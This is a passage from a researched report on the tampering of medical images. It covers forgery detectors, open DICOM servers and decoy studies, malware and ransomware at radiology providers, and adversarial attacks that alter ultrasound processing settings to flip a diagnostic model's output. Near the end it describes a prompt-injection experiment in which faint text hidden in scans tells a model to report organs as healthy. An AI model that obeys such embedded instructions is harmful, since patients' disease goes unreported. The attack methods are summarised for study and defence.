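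Part of this spread must come from differences in the fakes. The Medical Republic's *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists* reports that researchers in the study RSNA publicised screened out images with large artefacts or obvious anatomical errors beforehand. A careful forger would do the same, but unattended software could do so only with an automatic check. The Edinburgh and RSNA studies found no link between a radiologist's years of experience and success at spotting fakes, which weakens the objection that Mirsky and colleagues merely chose junior readers.

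These experiments measure what radiologists notice on a screen. They do not document any change in a patient's care, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes the same point about the RSNA study.

A forger also needs less preparation than in 2019. CT-GAN depended on scans in which radiologists had already marked the nodules. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) develops a method that learns from unmarked CT scans, in order to examine how a lung-cancer risk model reaches its predictions. The method can remove a nodule, or transplant an existing one and adapt it to its new surroundings. This adaptation was the main thing missing from the tumours pasted in 2019, so whether a tumour is pasted or generated is no longer a reliable guide to how good the forgery will look.

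### Software that looks for edits

Software might detect edits that radiologists can't see. Some methods for ordinary photographs look for breaks in the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves on every picture. Mirsky and colleagues found that one of these methods did not work unmodified on their tampered scans, because the reconstruction that produces a CT image alters the noise.

Newer detectors learn from examples of edited scans, and they usually do worse on scans edited by a program they have not seen before. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *HexMIL*. Their detector examines small patches of each slice, gives more weight to the most suspicious patches and slices, and produces one score for the whole scan. In each round, they trained it on the output of one generator and tested it on the output of three others, which included CT-GAN in most rounds. It reached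 an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best rival detector. In its hardest round, when it was trained on CT-GAN and tested on a newer diffusion model, its AUC was 0.84.

The detector also marks the most suspicious point for a radiologist to check, and that point fell inside the altered region about 71% of the time. Every scan in the test, edited or not, came from LIDC-IDRI, and Pontorno and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test the detector on scans from other hospitals and other parts of the body. They also report that an earlier detector, which needed no labelled forgeries, worked well on added tumours but had trouble detecting removals, because the filled-in region is statistically close to healthy tissue. Radiologists had the same difficulty with removals in 2019.

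Chen and colleagues got higher scores on two-dimensional images. Their detector classified 99.2% of images correctly when trained on all ten image editors, and 93.9% when four of the most advanced were left out of training. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, classified about 69% correctly and misclassified roughly a third of the genuine images as fake. *CTForensics* (2026) covers CT, but its detector handles one slice at a time. The paper leaves consistency between slices, which a forger has to get right, to future work.

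False alarms would also be a problem for hospitals. The detector built by Chen and colleagues wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine images when the four editors were left out of its training. If one image in 1,000 were forged, staff would have to investigate some 70 genuine images for each forgery they caught. An insurer checking a few disputed claims might tolerate that, but a radiology department handling hundreds of scans a day would probably start to ignore the warnings.

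A detector would also give the attacker a reason to combine the two kinds of tampering. The detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker who had added a tumour could try to hide it from the detector with an adversarial perturbation. Neither Pontorno and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues include such an attacker in their main experiments.

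## Image archives open to the internet, and what visitors did there

Tapping the cable in the Israeli hospital required entering the CT room, but attackers can reach some image servers from anywhere because the owners have connected them to the internet without requiring a password. Several teams have counted these servers since 2023. Others have put decoy servers online and recorded what strangers tried to do. These recordings are the most direct evidence so far on whether outsiders try to alter medical images or only read them.

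### Why a server may not ask for a password

According to DICOM's *Security* page, the standard "merely facilitates the use of encryption but does not mandate it". DICOM has supported TLS since 1999, but software makers can omit it and hospitals can leave it switched off.

Access control is optional too. The security part of the standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), describes how two machines can prove their identity and detect tampering, but sets no rules on who may do what. NEMA, the US trade association that publishes the standard, assumes that each machine is already secure locally before it exchanges anything with another, which is reasonable on a closed hospital network but not on the open internet.

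A DICOM session begins with a handshake called an association. The client gives its own name and the server's, known as AE titles. It may also send a username and password or some other proof of identity, but the server can ignore them. Many servers check only the AE titles, and others check nothing. AE titles make poor passwords because they cross the network in plain text and manufacturers publish the default ones. Nico Brüggemann and colleagues scanned the internet for *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*. They had 3,355 connection attempts fail because they gave the wrong title, and found 170 machines that leaked valid titles through a neighbouring service.

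In *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Yazdanmehr (2023) sorted 3,806 servers by these checks. 2,920 checked nothing, 758 relied on a default or common title, and 128 had a strong check, such as a list of permitted network addresses. Those 128 are 3.4% of the total, although a slide heading in the talk gives the share with effective protection as below 1%.

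Default settings are part of the reason image archives are open to outsiders. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Ricardo Yaben and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark installed four archive servers and two viewing programs from five manufacturers. Most of these products started an unencrypted DICOM server by default, and none required a login for DICOM connections. Only one checked AE titles and network addresses without further setup. After the handshake, a client could run every DICOM command. The team had turned off the test computer's firewall, so installing these products would not necessarily open them to the internet. Someone would still have to let outside traffic through, on purpose or by mistake.

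### Reading an archive and writing to it

An archive answers searches (C-FIND) and sends out images (C-GET), but it must also accept new images (C-STORE), because scanners deliver their scans that way. The standard does not require a server to be stricter about C-STORE than about C-ECHO, the harmless connection test. A server that accepts connections from anyone may therefore also accept images from anyone.

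Yazdanmehr demonstrated how someone could use this to tamper with an existing scan. After reading the scan's identifiers from the server, an attacker could send a forged image labelled as part of the same series. The server would file it with the genuine images, and a doctor who opened the scan would receive the forged image along with the rest. Yazdanmehr suggested that an attacker might use this method to ruin a series or add false signs of illness, but did not report that anyone had done so.

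Of the 3,806 servers in that study, 1,159 offered search and retrieval, and the other 2,647 offered only storage. More servers may therefore let outsiders add images than retrieve them. But an attacker who can't search a server would have to get a patient's identifiers elsewhere before adding an image to that patient's scan. Without them, the attacker could still send a scan of an invented patient.

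The forged image in the demonstration was added to the genuine ones without replacing any of them. That is enough for some content edits, because an extra slice showing a tumour might alarm a radiologist, although it could also look out of place between its neighbours. Adding a slice is less useful for an adversarial perturbation, because the original is still there and a model that analyses the scan would probably receive both. The attacker would have to replace the original or submit a whole perturbed scan as a new examination. Whether a new file can overwrite an old one presumably depends on the server's software.

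Where an open archive also stores a diagnostic model's findings, as in the system that Chatterjee and colleagues built, a stranger who could both write to it and read from it might be able to submit altered scans and look up the results. That would provide the repeated queries that a black-box attack needs. None of the published counts or decoy studies reports anyone trying this, and the counts do not record which servers have a diagnostic model attached.

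### Counting the open servers

In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 internet (the older address system, which most of these servers use) three times, on five ports commonly used for DICOM. They found 6,646 addresses that appeared to run a DICOM service and removed 2,625 of them (39%) as decoys or noise.

Two criteria accounted for nearly all the removals. The team discarded 1,419 addresses that responded as DICOM servers on more than three ports. Most responded on all five, which a real archive has little reason to do. The team discarded another 1,194 because their replies lacked an identifier that the standard requires. Dicompot, a widely available decoy, also omits it. The team acknowledges that other software might too, so the filter may have removed some genuine servers.

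Of the 4,021 addresses left, 42 refused the handshake. The other 3,979 accepted it without proof of identity, and none used encryption. Outdated software ran on 1,782, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

The team never tested whether a stranger could read or write images on these servers. After the handshake, their program sent only a C-ECHO, because further commands could have exposed patients' data. They treat a successful C-ECHO as a sign that other commands would probably work too.

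Brüggemann and colleagues went a step further in October 2025 and tested whether a stranger could get access to patient data. They found 9,141 DICOM services, of which 4,500 answered a C-ECHO. They then searched for a single patient record on each service that accepted searches, and looked only at the status code of the reply. Only 1,780 services gave access, about 40% of those that had answered the C-ECHO, which suggests that a C-ECHO reply is a weak guide to whether a stranger can read patient data. If the same share held for the 3,979 servers in the Danish count, roughly 1,600 of them would be readable. Neither team tried to store an image on anyone else's server, so no similar estimate is possible for writing.

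Another recent count comes from a security company. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, rather than contacting the servers directly.

| Count | Period | Removal of decoys | Servers found | Narrower result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdanmehr | Published 2023 | Yes, but method undisclosed | 3,806 | 1,159 offered search and retrieval |
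| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | None | 9,141 services at 8,169 addresses | 1,780 services gave access to patient data |
| Huq and Alves | November–December 2025 | Yes, using several checks | 3,627 | None accessed |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | Yes, with published criteria | 6,646 addresses before filtering | 3,979 accepted strangers |

These totals differ mainly because the teams counted different things. Brüggemann and colleagues counted services, so a machine that answers on three ports counts three times, and their 1,780 open services were at only 1,129 addresses. Their total of 9,141 also includes thousands of services that refused the handshake. The 4,562 that accepted it are a closer match for the 3,979 in the Danish count. They also searched part of the newer IPv6 address system, which added only 20 DICOM hosts.

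Decoys, also called honeypots, probably explain much of the remaining difference. Brüggemann and colleagues did not remove them, and when they sent a questionnaire to owners of exposed systems, 13 of the 26 who replied volunteered that their system was a decoy. The share across the whole internet is probably lower than half, since people who run decoys are more likely than busy clinics to answer a security researcher's email.

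The company's count may also include decoys, despite its checks. About a third of the servers it counted, 1,175, did not identify their software, and Yaben and colleagues discarded 1,194 addresses for essentially the same omission. Huq and Alves also found 321 servers running a 2009 version of the OsiriX viewer, and warned that an attacker who could break into one could break into all of them. Some of the 321 may be decoys, because OsiriX is not among the products that Yaben and colleagues identified after filtering, and while notifying people of their findings, they learned of 147 decoys that imitate it.

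Counts for the UK alone vary just as much. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* reports more than 30 systems, found by checking only one port. Huq and Alves found 75, and Brüggemann and colleagues found 133 addresses, of which 58 gave access to patient data.

### Who owns them, and what happened when researchers told the owners

Nobody knows how many of these servers hold a working hospital's images. Yaben and colleagues matched addresses against a commercial database and checked the results by hand, but could link only five addresses to hospitals, plus several clinics. Huq and Alves counted 334 organisations without naming them. Of these, 231 were in healthcare, including hospitals, clinics, imaging centres and laboratories.

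Few hospitals were identified, but some of the other servers may also be in clinical use. Yazdanmehr found that over 73% of servers were in the cloud or on DSL lines, where the address often identifies the hosting company or internet provider rather than the clinic. An unidentified server could also belong to a vet or a research laboratory, or hold only test images. Most of the servers that Yaben and colleagues found used open-source DICOM libraries, which manufacturers build into many products, including archives and printers. The team could identify only 256 servers as specific archive products.

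Notifying the owners made little difference. About half of the services that Yaben and colleagues had reached in January were unreachable by April, before anyone had received a warning. Most of these had probably changed address or been temporary. The team then sent its warnings and scanned again in May. Fewer than 5% of the changes since April actually reduced risk, and the team could not tell whether the warnings had caused them. Only one of the five hospital addresses was still reachable in May, and it was running software with severe known flaws. Most manufacturers who replied were resistant or sceptical, and some blamed their customers for setting the products up badly.

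Brüggemann and colleagues sent warnings about 5,806 hosts, some of them running other medical protocols, and repeated their scans after four weeks. By then 3,004 DICOM hosts had disappeared and 2,854 new ones had appeared, a net fall of 1.64%. Of the 26 owners who answered the questionnaire, 24 said they had exposed the system deliberately, as one would expect if many of them were running decoys.

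This turnover also means that an attacker who found a particular patient's scans on an open server might not find them at the same address a month later.

### The disputed number of patient records

Researchers cite Yazdanmehr's study for how much patient data these servers expose, but give three different figures. Yaben and colleagues give over 16 million personal records, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) give over 43.5 million patient records in *DICOMHawk*, and Brüggemann and colleagues give over 59 million.

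All three figures come from Yazdanmehr's slides, which list 16.1 million records of personal information, such as names, birth dates and addresses, and 43.5 million records of health information, such as examination results and referring doctors. These two counts add up to the "over 59M" in the talk's headline.

None of these figures is clearly a count of patients. One person may have had several examinations, and someone whose name and scan were both on a server would presumably appear in both categories. The 16.1 million might be closest to the number of people, but the slides don't explain how Yazdanmehr handled duplicates.

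Yaben and colleagues divide the records among all 3,806 servers, which is also misleading because only 1,159 offered search and retrieval. To make the count, Yazdanmehr tested ways of retrieving data from the servers. Yaben and colleagues consider this ethically unacceptable and would not repeat it. Brüggemann and colleagues limited themselves to one record per service. Nobody appears to have checked the totals independently.

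### What visitors did at the decoys

A team from the same Danish university built DICOMHawk, a decoy that imitates an image archive with a web login page. It holds real, anonymised scans from a public collection under invented patient names. It also accepts C-STORE, so a visitor could upload a forged image. Elzer and colleagues ran it for 424 days, from June 2025 to August 2026, on their university's network and on a rented server in New York. They added a second rented server, in Frankfurt, in January 2026. A network problem stopped the logging between November and December 2025.

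| Decoy | Running time | C-ECHO | C-FIND | C-GET | C-STORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICOMHawk | 424 days | 66 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Dicompot | 324 days | 212 | 15 | 0 | Cannot accept it |
| Fraunhofer decoy | 9 months | About 2,990 | About 420 | Not reported | Not reported |

DICOMHawk logged 9,889 sessions from 2,985 addresses, but visitors sent only 93 commands. In more than 99% of sessions, they connected and left without sending a command, as automated scanners do.

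Academic scanners sent most of the searches. One university address sent 15 of the 26, each a request for the names of all patients, and a second university sent two more. Elzer and colleagues think the first was part of a long-running survey of the internet. Four searches came from a hosting company, apparently in Turkey. A visitor using an address registered to Proton searched twice for a name that no patient would have, perhaps to test, without collecting anyone's data, whether the server answered searches.

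Only two of the six visitors who searched the archive behaved much like a curious or malicious person. One, on a German internet connection, used a commercial viewing program, which suggests a person was operating it. The other, on a connection from the US provider Comcast, listed all the examinations and then requested one of them with the only C-GET command in the study.

Elzer and colleagues report 67 medical-related attacks, but they count every C-FIND and C-GET request as an attack, including the 17 academic searches. By that definition, Brüggemann and colleagues' survey was also an attack on every server that accepted their search. Forty of the 67 were failed logins on the web page, with usernames such as "nurse" and "ortho". Some of these could have come from hospital staff who had reached the wrong page, since one of the nine addresses behind them belonged to a large Indian medical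 institute. The page received 76,614 failed logins altogether, nearly all from automated programs guessing passwords for unrelated software.

Yaben and colleagues ran two copies of Dicompot, one at their university and one in Frankfurt, for 324 days up to April 2026. The raw logs contained 23,405 sessions, but only 4,998 remained after the team removed traffic that was not DICOM, much of it from the university's own network scanner. Visitors sent 15 searches and retrieved all 50 invented patient records each time. An academic address sent 12 of the 15, although the institution says on its website it conducts only non-malicious scans. Two of the three addresses that searched Dicompot also visited DICOMHawk, so the results from the two systems partly cover the same visitors.

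Many more visitors tested the connection to Dicompot than searched it. Yaben and colleagues suggest that skilled attackers recognised the decoy and left. Dicompot is easy to recognise, since Shodan labelled both copies as honeypots and the team's own filter also detected them.

DICOMHawk provides a partial check on this explanation, because Shodan classified it as a medical device. During an 86-day comparison, it attracted 48% more sessions per day than Dicompot in the cloud and 18% more at the university. But it recorded five searches, while Dicompot recorded four. If Dicompot had been deterring many would-be data thieves, a more convincing decoy should have caught more of them. These counts are too small to be conclusive, and a skilled attacker may have recognised both decoys.

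The third decoy in the table was simpler, with fixed replies and nothing to make it look like a hospital. Brüggemann, who works at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and colleagues ran it on a rented German server from November 2024 to August 2025. It received 3,425 DICOM requests from 1,283 addresses, of which 87.36% were C-ECHO requests and 12.35% were C-FIND searches. The team attributes some of this traffic to scanning services such as Shodan and Censys, but doesn't say how many of the searches came from researchers. It also doesn't report the type of the remaining 0.29%, about ten requests, so the results don't rule out attempts to write.

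Elzer and colleagues also describe another team's extended version of Dicompot, which does support C-STORE. Over three months in 2025, it collected 14,831 log entries but no DICOM commands.

### How much the absence of write attempts proves

Visitors could not store images on Dicompot, so its empty record is not evidence for or against tampering. Almost all the evidence that strangers do not write to open archives comes from DICOMHawk, with a little from the extended Dicompot.

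This is fairly good evidence that no one ran an automated campaign to upload forged images to every open DICOM server. Such a campaign would very probably have reached at least one copy of DICOMHawk, unless it happened during the gap in the logs or the attacker had learned to avoid the decoy.

The decoy logs are weak evidence against occasional attacks. The three copies of DICOMHawk collected roughly two and a half years of logs in total. If attackers chose servers at random, finding no write attempts in those logs would still be statistically compatible with slightly more than one attempt per server per year. Across 3,979 open servers, that could mean over 4,000 attempts a year. There is no sign that this is happening, but the logs can't rule it out.

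Another problem is that none of these decoys were in a hospital's network. Their locations were plausible, since universities often host clinical systems and some hospitals rent cloud servers, but Elzer and colleagues acknowledge that more determined attackers may concentrate on real healthcare networks.

The decoys are least informative about an attacker who wants to change one person's diagnosis. That attacker needs the archive that holds the person's scans and has no reason to visit a server of invented patients. If the hospital's archive were open to the internet, the attempt would appear only in that archive's logs, assuming anyone kept them. None of these teams examined the logs of a real open archive.

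## Malicious software on scanners, viewing stations and archives

The decoys held no real patient data, but intruders have also broken into real imaging systems, including computers that control scanners. Security companies, hospitals and regulators have published accounts of some of these intruders spying, stealing files, mining cryptocurrency and encrypting data for ransom. None of these accounts describes an intruder changing what a scan shows, although some intruders probably had enough control to do it.

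### Kwampirs on X-ray and MRI computers

Kwampirs is a program that gives an intruder remote access to a Windows computer. In 2018, the security company Symantec reported in *New Orangeworm attack group targets the healthcare sector* that a group it calls Orangeworm had installed Kwampirs at healthcare organisations and their suppliers in the US, Europe and Asia. Some of the infected machines ran the software that operates X-ray and MRI scanners. The group was also interested in computers that patients use to fill in consent forms.

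Symantec doesn't report how Orangeworm first entered a hospital's network, but suspects that the group attacked equipment manufacturers, IT firms and logistics companies to reach their healthcare customers. Once on a computer, Kwampirs collected basic details about it, which the group probably used to decide whether it was worth pursuing. If it was, the malware copied itself to other computers through shared network folders. This old technique can still work on systems such as Windows XP, which Symantec considered much more common in healthcare than elsewhere.

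Orangeworm had hit at least 100 organisations since January 2015, according to Dark Reading's *US Healthcare Firms Among Dozens Hit in 'Orangeworm' Cyberattack Campaign*, which says the aim was to steal data about advanced medical equipment. Symantec also thought corporate espionage was likely but said the exact motives were unclear. Almost 40% of the confirmed victims were in healthcare. Symantec does not say how many scanner computers were infected, and it does not mention any altered images.

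An intruder with remote access to a scanner's workstation could, in principle, alter new scans before they are sent to the archive. Orangeworm kept its access for years with little effort to hide. Its malware produced conspicuous network traffic and never changed how it contacted its operators. An intruder who hid better and wanted to falsify scans might keep access for at least as long.

### Fake and infected viewing programs

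The network security company Forescout looked for medical malware on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. *Healthcare Malware Hunt, Part 1* (Amri, Molige and dos Santos, 2025) describes 29 files that posed as the main program of a Philips DICOM viewer. People in the US or Canada uploaded them between December 2024 and January 2025. Forescout attributes the files to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group that had previously focused on Chinese-speaking victims.

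Opening the fake viewer installed a backdoor that gave the group control of the computer. The malware switched off security software, then added a keylogger, which records what the user types, and a program that mined cryptocurrency. The group therefore probably wanted to steal information and make money. Amri and colleagues do not describe any function for changing images.

Forescout could not confirm how the files reached their victims. Silver Fox has used deceptive emails and manipulated search results before, so some people may have looked for a viewer online and downloaded the wrong one. The group disguised its malware as a Philips product, but Forescout has no evidence that anyone hacked Philips or its devices. It's also unclear how many people the campaign affected, because the 29 files are different versions of the malware, and each could have infected many computers or none.

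The victims were probably patients, who often use such viewers to look at their scans at home. Amri and colleagues warn that an infected laptop could carry the malware into a hospital, or into a programme that treats patients at home using their own devices, though they report no case of this happening.

In a follow-up, *Cyber Threat Hunting in Healthcare, Part 2* (2025), the same team found 19 infected copies of syngo fastView, a Siemens viewer that hospitals give to patients with their images. Siemens no longer maintains the viewer and never intended it for medical workstations. The copies carried Floxif, malware from 2012 that attaches itself to whatever programs it finds on a computer and can then download more malware. Floxif may therefore have infected the viewers by accident, most likely on patients' own computers.

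The team also searched for malware that directly misused DICOM or HL7, the standard that hospital systems use to exchange text records, and found none. This is only mildly reassuring. Software that altered a scan on a radiologist's screen would not need to send any DICOM commands, because the viewer would already have fetched the scan, and malware written for a single hospital might never appear on VirusTotal.

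### Ransomware and theft at radiology providers

US healthcare organisations suffered 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in 2025, more than any other critical sector, according to FBI figures cited in *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, 2026). Several radiology companies have published notices about their incidents, including Vital Imaging's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Charlotte Radiology's *Notice to Patients* (2026) and one from Triad Radiology Associates (2026). In April 2026, HHS announced a settlement with Assured Imaging, a screening company, over an older ransomware attack.

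| Provider | Way in | What the intruder reached | Information at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triad Radiology Associates, July 2025 | An employee's email account | The contents of that account | Medical, insurance and bank details |
| Vital Imaging, February 2025 | Not disclosed | The company's network | Copied files, some with diagnostic results |
| Charlotte Radiology, March–April 2026 | A vendor that provided non-clinical support | Part of the vendor's system | Documents with patient information |
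| Assured Imaging, reported May 2020 | Not disclosed | A server, which ransomware infected | Diagnoses, lab results and treatment details of 244,813 people |

None of these accounts mentions an altered image or establishes that the intruder reached an image archive. The intruders mostly obtained text, such as names, identity numbers and diagnoses, which criminals can sell or use for extortion. The same may be true of Radia, a radiology group in Washington State. The ransomware group Chaos claimed in July 2026 to hold 655 gigabytes of Radia's data. The source for this claim is *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) by Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm that was looking for clients, and Radia had not confirmed the theft.

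Someone gained unauthorized access to the mobile image archive (PACS) of six South Korean military hospitals in November and December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Access Detected in Military Medical Imaging System*. The defence ministry said poor management had left the system vulnerable. Investigators found about 8 gigabytes of network traffic, roughly the size of 27 uncompressed lung CTs, but could not determine which images or whose information the intruder had seen. They were also unsure whether the access was a deliberate attack. The ministry does not mention altered images, but if investigators could not tell from its records which scans someone had opened, they might not be able to tell which ones someone had changed either.

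Nobody noticed the Korean intrusion until a security inspection in April 2026. AuntMinnie reports an even longer delay at Radiology Associates of Richmond, a US imaging provider, where intruders stole the data of more than 1.4 million people in April 2024 and the company did not find out until May 2025. Behrends recounts in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that ransomware spread unnoticed through the Irish health service's network for several weeks in 2021 before it encrypted anything. It had entered when someone opened a deceptive email on an administrative computer. In cases like these, intruders who wanted to falsify scans might have had plenty of time, provided they could get from the infected computers to the imaging systems.

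Ransomware changes image files only by making them unreadable, so nobody would base a diagnosis on the altered files. It can also damage the record indirectly. James Whitfill, an executive at a US hospital group, told Keen that most scanners start deleting old images once their storage is full, so a long network outage can destroy scans that never reached the archive. Staff may also have to match reports with images by hand afterwards, and are likely to make mistakes.

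A criminal could instead attempt extortion by altering some scans and demanding payment to reveal which ones, a possibility HHS raised in its 2019 briefing. According to Behrends, Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, described a similar scheme in 2026. An attacker could corrupt a small percentage of a hospital's files, leaving staff unable to tell true data from false.

Content edits would suit this scheme better than perturbations because the attacker would have to frighten the hospital. A few obviously forged tumours would probably do that, whereas radiologists would still read a perturbed scan correctly. The attacker could also alter five scans and claim to have altered 5,000.

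Good backups would weaken the threat. The pixels of a finished scan should not normally change, so the hospital could compare each stored scan with an older backup and investigate any differences. This would miss scans the attacker altered before the first backup, for instance on the scanner's workstation. According to Whitfill, recovery teams already work backwards through backups to find out when an attack began.

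### A file that is both an image and a program

In 2019, Markel Picado Ortiz of the security company Cylera found that a DICOM file could also be a working Windows program. A DICOM file begins with a 128-byte preamble whose content the standard does not fix. The standard leaves this space open so that both DICOM software and other software can process the same file, according to DICOM's (2019) statement on the discovery and the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2019-11687*).

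The same freedom lets an attacker put the start of a program in the preamble. The rest can sit among the other data that accompany the image in the file. CISA's *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, confirms that the program can work while the image stays readable, so a radiologist who opened the file in a viewer would see the scan as usual.

Opening the scan does not run the program, however. According to DICOM, the program might run if somebody tricks a user into launching the file, or if other malware already on the computer launches it. The flaw mainly concerns files on discs and other storage media. Scanners, archives and viewers do not transmit the preamble when they exchange images with the standard's own network commands, according to DICOM. An infected disc that a patient brings from another hospital is therefore a more plausible carrier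 than a scan sent from the CT room.

The flaw lets attackers hide malware in medical images, and perhaps get it past staff who regard such images as harmless. It also makes the malware harder to remove safely. PCrisk's *Malware Hidden in Medical Imagery* quotes a warning that routine responses to malware could delete the patient's data along with it, or leak the data, for instance if someone sent the infected file to an outside company for analysis.

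But a dual-purpose file can contain exactly the pixels that the scanner produced, with no perturbation or content edit. The flaw would contribute to image tampering only if the hidden program then altered other scans, and the program would need the same access to do that as malware that had arrived by email.

Hospitals and software makers can block this route fairly easily. DICOM recommends scanning discs for viruses and preventing computers from running programs straight from them. DICOM (2024) also suggests that software test the preamble for executable content.

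### Software on the viewer or beside the model

Malware on a radiologist's workstation could alter a scan after it arrives from the archive and before the radiologist reads it. Encrypting network traffic would not prevent this, because the workstation has to decrypt the scan to display it. The malware could also check whose scan is open and change only one patient's.

If the malware changed only the picture on the screen, the archive would still hold the true scan, and an investigator who checked the archive later would find nothing wrong. But a colleague who opened the scan on another computer would also see the true version, so a forgery on one workstation is most likely to succeed when only one person reads the scan.

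For an adversarial perturbation, the equivalent position is the server that runs the diagnostic model. Software often resizes a scan and rescales its pixel values before the model analyses it, which can weaken a perturbation added earlier. Malware on the server could add the perturbation after these steps. It might also be able to copy the model's weights, which would make a white-box attack possible.

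An intruder with that much control could more easily change the model's answer directly, for example from "nodule found" to "no nodule", without calculating a perturbation. A perturbation would still make sense for someone who could alter the images going into the model but not the results coming out. It would also be harder to detect by rerunning the model on the saved scan. Without interference from the malware, a rerun would expose a rewritten result, but a perturbed scan would produce the same wrong answer again.

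Some newer models can also follow written instructions, and an attacker may be able to mislead them without computing a perturbation. Behrends describes an experiment in which researchers hid small or faint text in medical images, telling the model to describe the organ as healthy. Such text could make AI tools fail to report disease. An attacker could put the same text on every scan without knowing the model's weights. But this works only on models that read text in images, so it should not work on a model trained only to mark lung nodules.

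The server may belong to an outside company. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, note that hospitals often lack the computing power for large-scale analysis and send their data to such a company. Two US professional bodies, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, have warned that these cloud and AI services could become a single point of failure, according to Hardner (2026), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk*. An intruder at one of these companies might be able to alter scans from several hospitals before they reach the model. In the Charlotte breach, intruders reached radiology patients' data through a vendor, though that vendor did not analyse scans.

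### The search for a confirmed case

Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet carried out an attack like the one Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated. They gave no source, but the claim still appears to be true at the end of 2026. No hospital, regulator or security company appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder maliciously altered a patient's scan, whether by adding a perturbation or by editing its content.

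Recent writing on the subject still relies on imagined cases. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes an explicitly hypothetical case in which a radiologist finds a small growth on a chest X-ray and recommends further tests, which lead to a biopsy. The hospital later discovers that someone broke into its archive and inserted 47 synthetic images.

Expert opinion is of limited use here. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Keen that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. Chen also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to establish without data.

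The main claim to the contrary comes from forensic scientists in Seoul. In the abstract of *Forensic detection of medical image manipulation using PACS and DICOM artifacts*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2025) state that medical crime and insurance fraud through tampering have increased, but they name no case there. Even if they are right, a person who falsifies an image for an insurance claim may be a patient or a doctor who already has the file, which would be a different crime from breaking into a hospital to change someone else's diagnosis.

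Some fraudsters reuse X-rays without altering them. Dentistry Today describes a dental provider who used one X-ray of a toothless mouth to get insurers to approve expensive dentures for almost 40 patients. Another submitted one patient's X-rays 18 times. The software that caught these frauds searched for identical images and was not designed to detect edited ones. A dentist who had retouched each copy might have escaped notice, so fraudsters probably submit unaltered images less often than the known cases suggest.

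Tampering may also have happened in hospitals without anyone recognising it. The breach notices from radiology companies concern who may have seen or copied a patient's information, and an investigation focused on that question could easily miss a changed scan. Someone who added false tumours to hundreds of scans would probably attract attention, but a single removed tumour could pass for an ordinary missed diagnosis.

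Tampering can leave evidence for investigators to find. Oh and colleagues edited and deleted files in two widely used PACS products, covering 40 kinds of tampering, and studied the traces left in the files and on the computers. They then built a program to find these traces and tested it on 110 cases. It detected the tampering accurately, but the results depended on whether a change had reached the DICOM file itself. If malware altered only what appeared on a radiologist's screen, the archived file would contain no evidence, and investigators would have to find the malware on the workstation.

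## Changing the scanner's image-processing settings

A scanner's computer calculates the picture from the raw signals the scanner records, using settings for brightness, contrast and smoothing. Changing one setting can alter almost every pixel without anyone editing the finished file. An employee who operates the scanner, or an intruder who controls its computer, could try to mislead a diagnostic model this way. The Kwampirs malware might have given an intruder that control.

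### How an ultrasound scanner computes its picture

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the body and records the echoes. Tissue weakens sound on its way through, so the scanner's software amplifies the echoes that come from deeper down, which is called attenuation compensation. The software also converts the strength of each echo to decibels, a logarithmic scale, and applies two thresholds. Echoes below the lower threshold appear black and those above the upper one appear white. If the software spreads everything in between evenly over 256 grey levels, an echo of strength $A$ gets the level

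$$g = 255 \times \frac{A - T_{\text{low}}}{T_{\text{high}} - T_{\text{low}}}.$$

In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020) tested whether small changes to the attenuation compensation and the two thresholds could make a model give the wrong diagnosis. They trained a neural network to recognise fatty liver disease, using images of 178 patients from one scanner and 33 from another. Every patient had had a liver biopsy, which showed whether they had the disease. For the 33 patients, the team also had the raw signals, which let them recompute each image with different settings.

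The normal settings were an attenuation of 0.9 decibels per centimetre per megahertz and thresholds of 10 and 55 decibels. With these, the network diagnosed 27 of the 33 patients correctly. The team then attacked each of the 27 cases separately, as follows:

1. Their program computed the image with one setting slightly higher and then slightly lower, and compared the network's error on the two versions. It did the same for the other two settings.
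2. It moved each setting one step in the direction that increased the error.
3. It repeated this until the network gave the wrong diagnosis or the settings reached their limits, which were 0.5 to 1.3 for attenuation, 5 to 15 decibels for the lower threshold and 50 to 60 for the upper one.

This black-box attack needed the network's confidence as well as its diagnosis. It also used the biopsy result to calculate the error, though an attacker could presumably use the network's first answer instead.

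The attack made 13 of the 27 correct diagnoses wrong, a success rate of 48%. In the other 14 cases, the settings reached their limits before the diagnosis changed. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 68%.

In one successful case, a patient with fatty liver, the program changed the attenuation from 0.9 to 1.05, the lower threshold from 10 to 11.5 decibels and the upper threshold from 55 to 54.5. Judging by the step sizes, it could have reached these values in three rounds, or about 20 queries. That is very few for a black-box attack, because the program had only three numbers to adjust, while an attacker who perturbs pixels may have to work out a direction for hundreds of thousands of them.

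### Whether a doctor would notice

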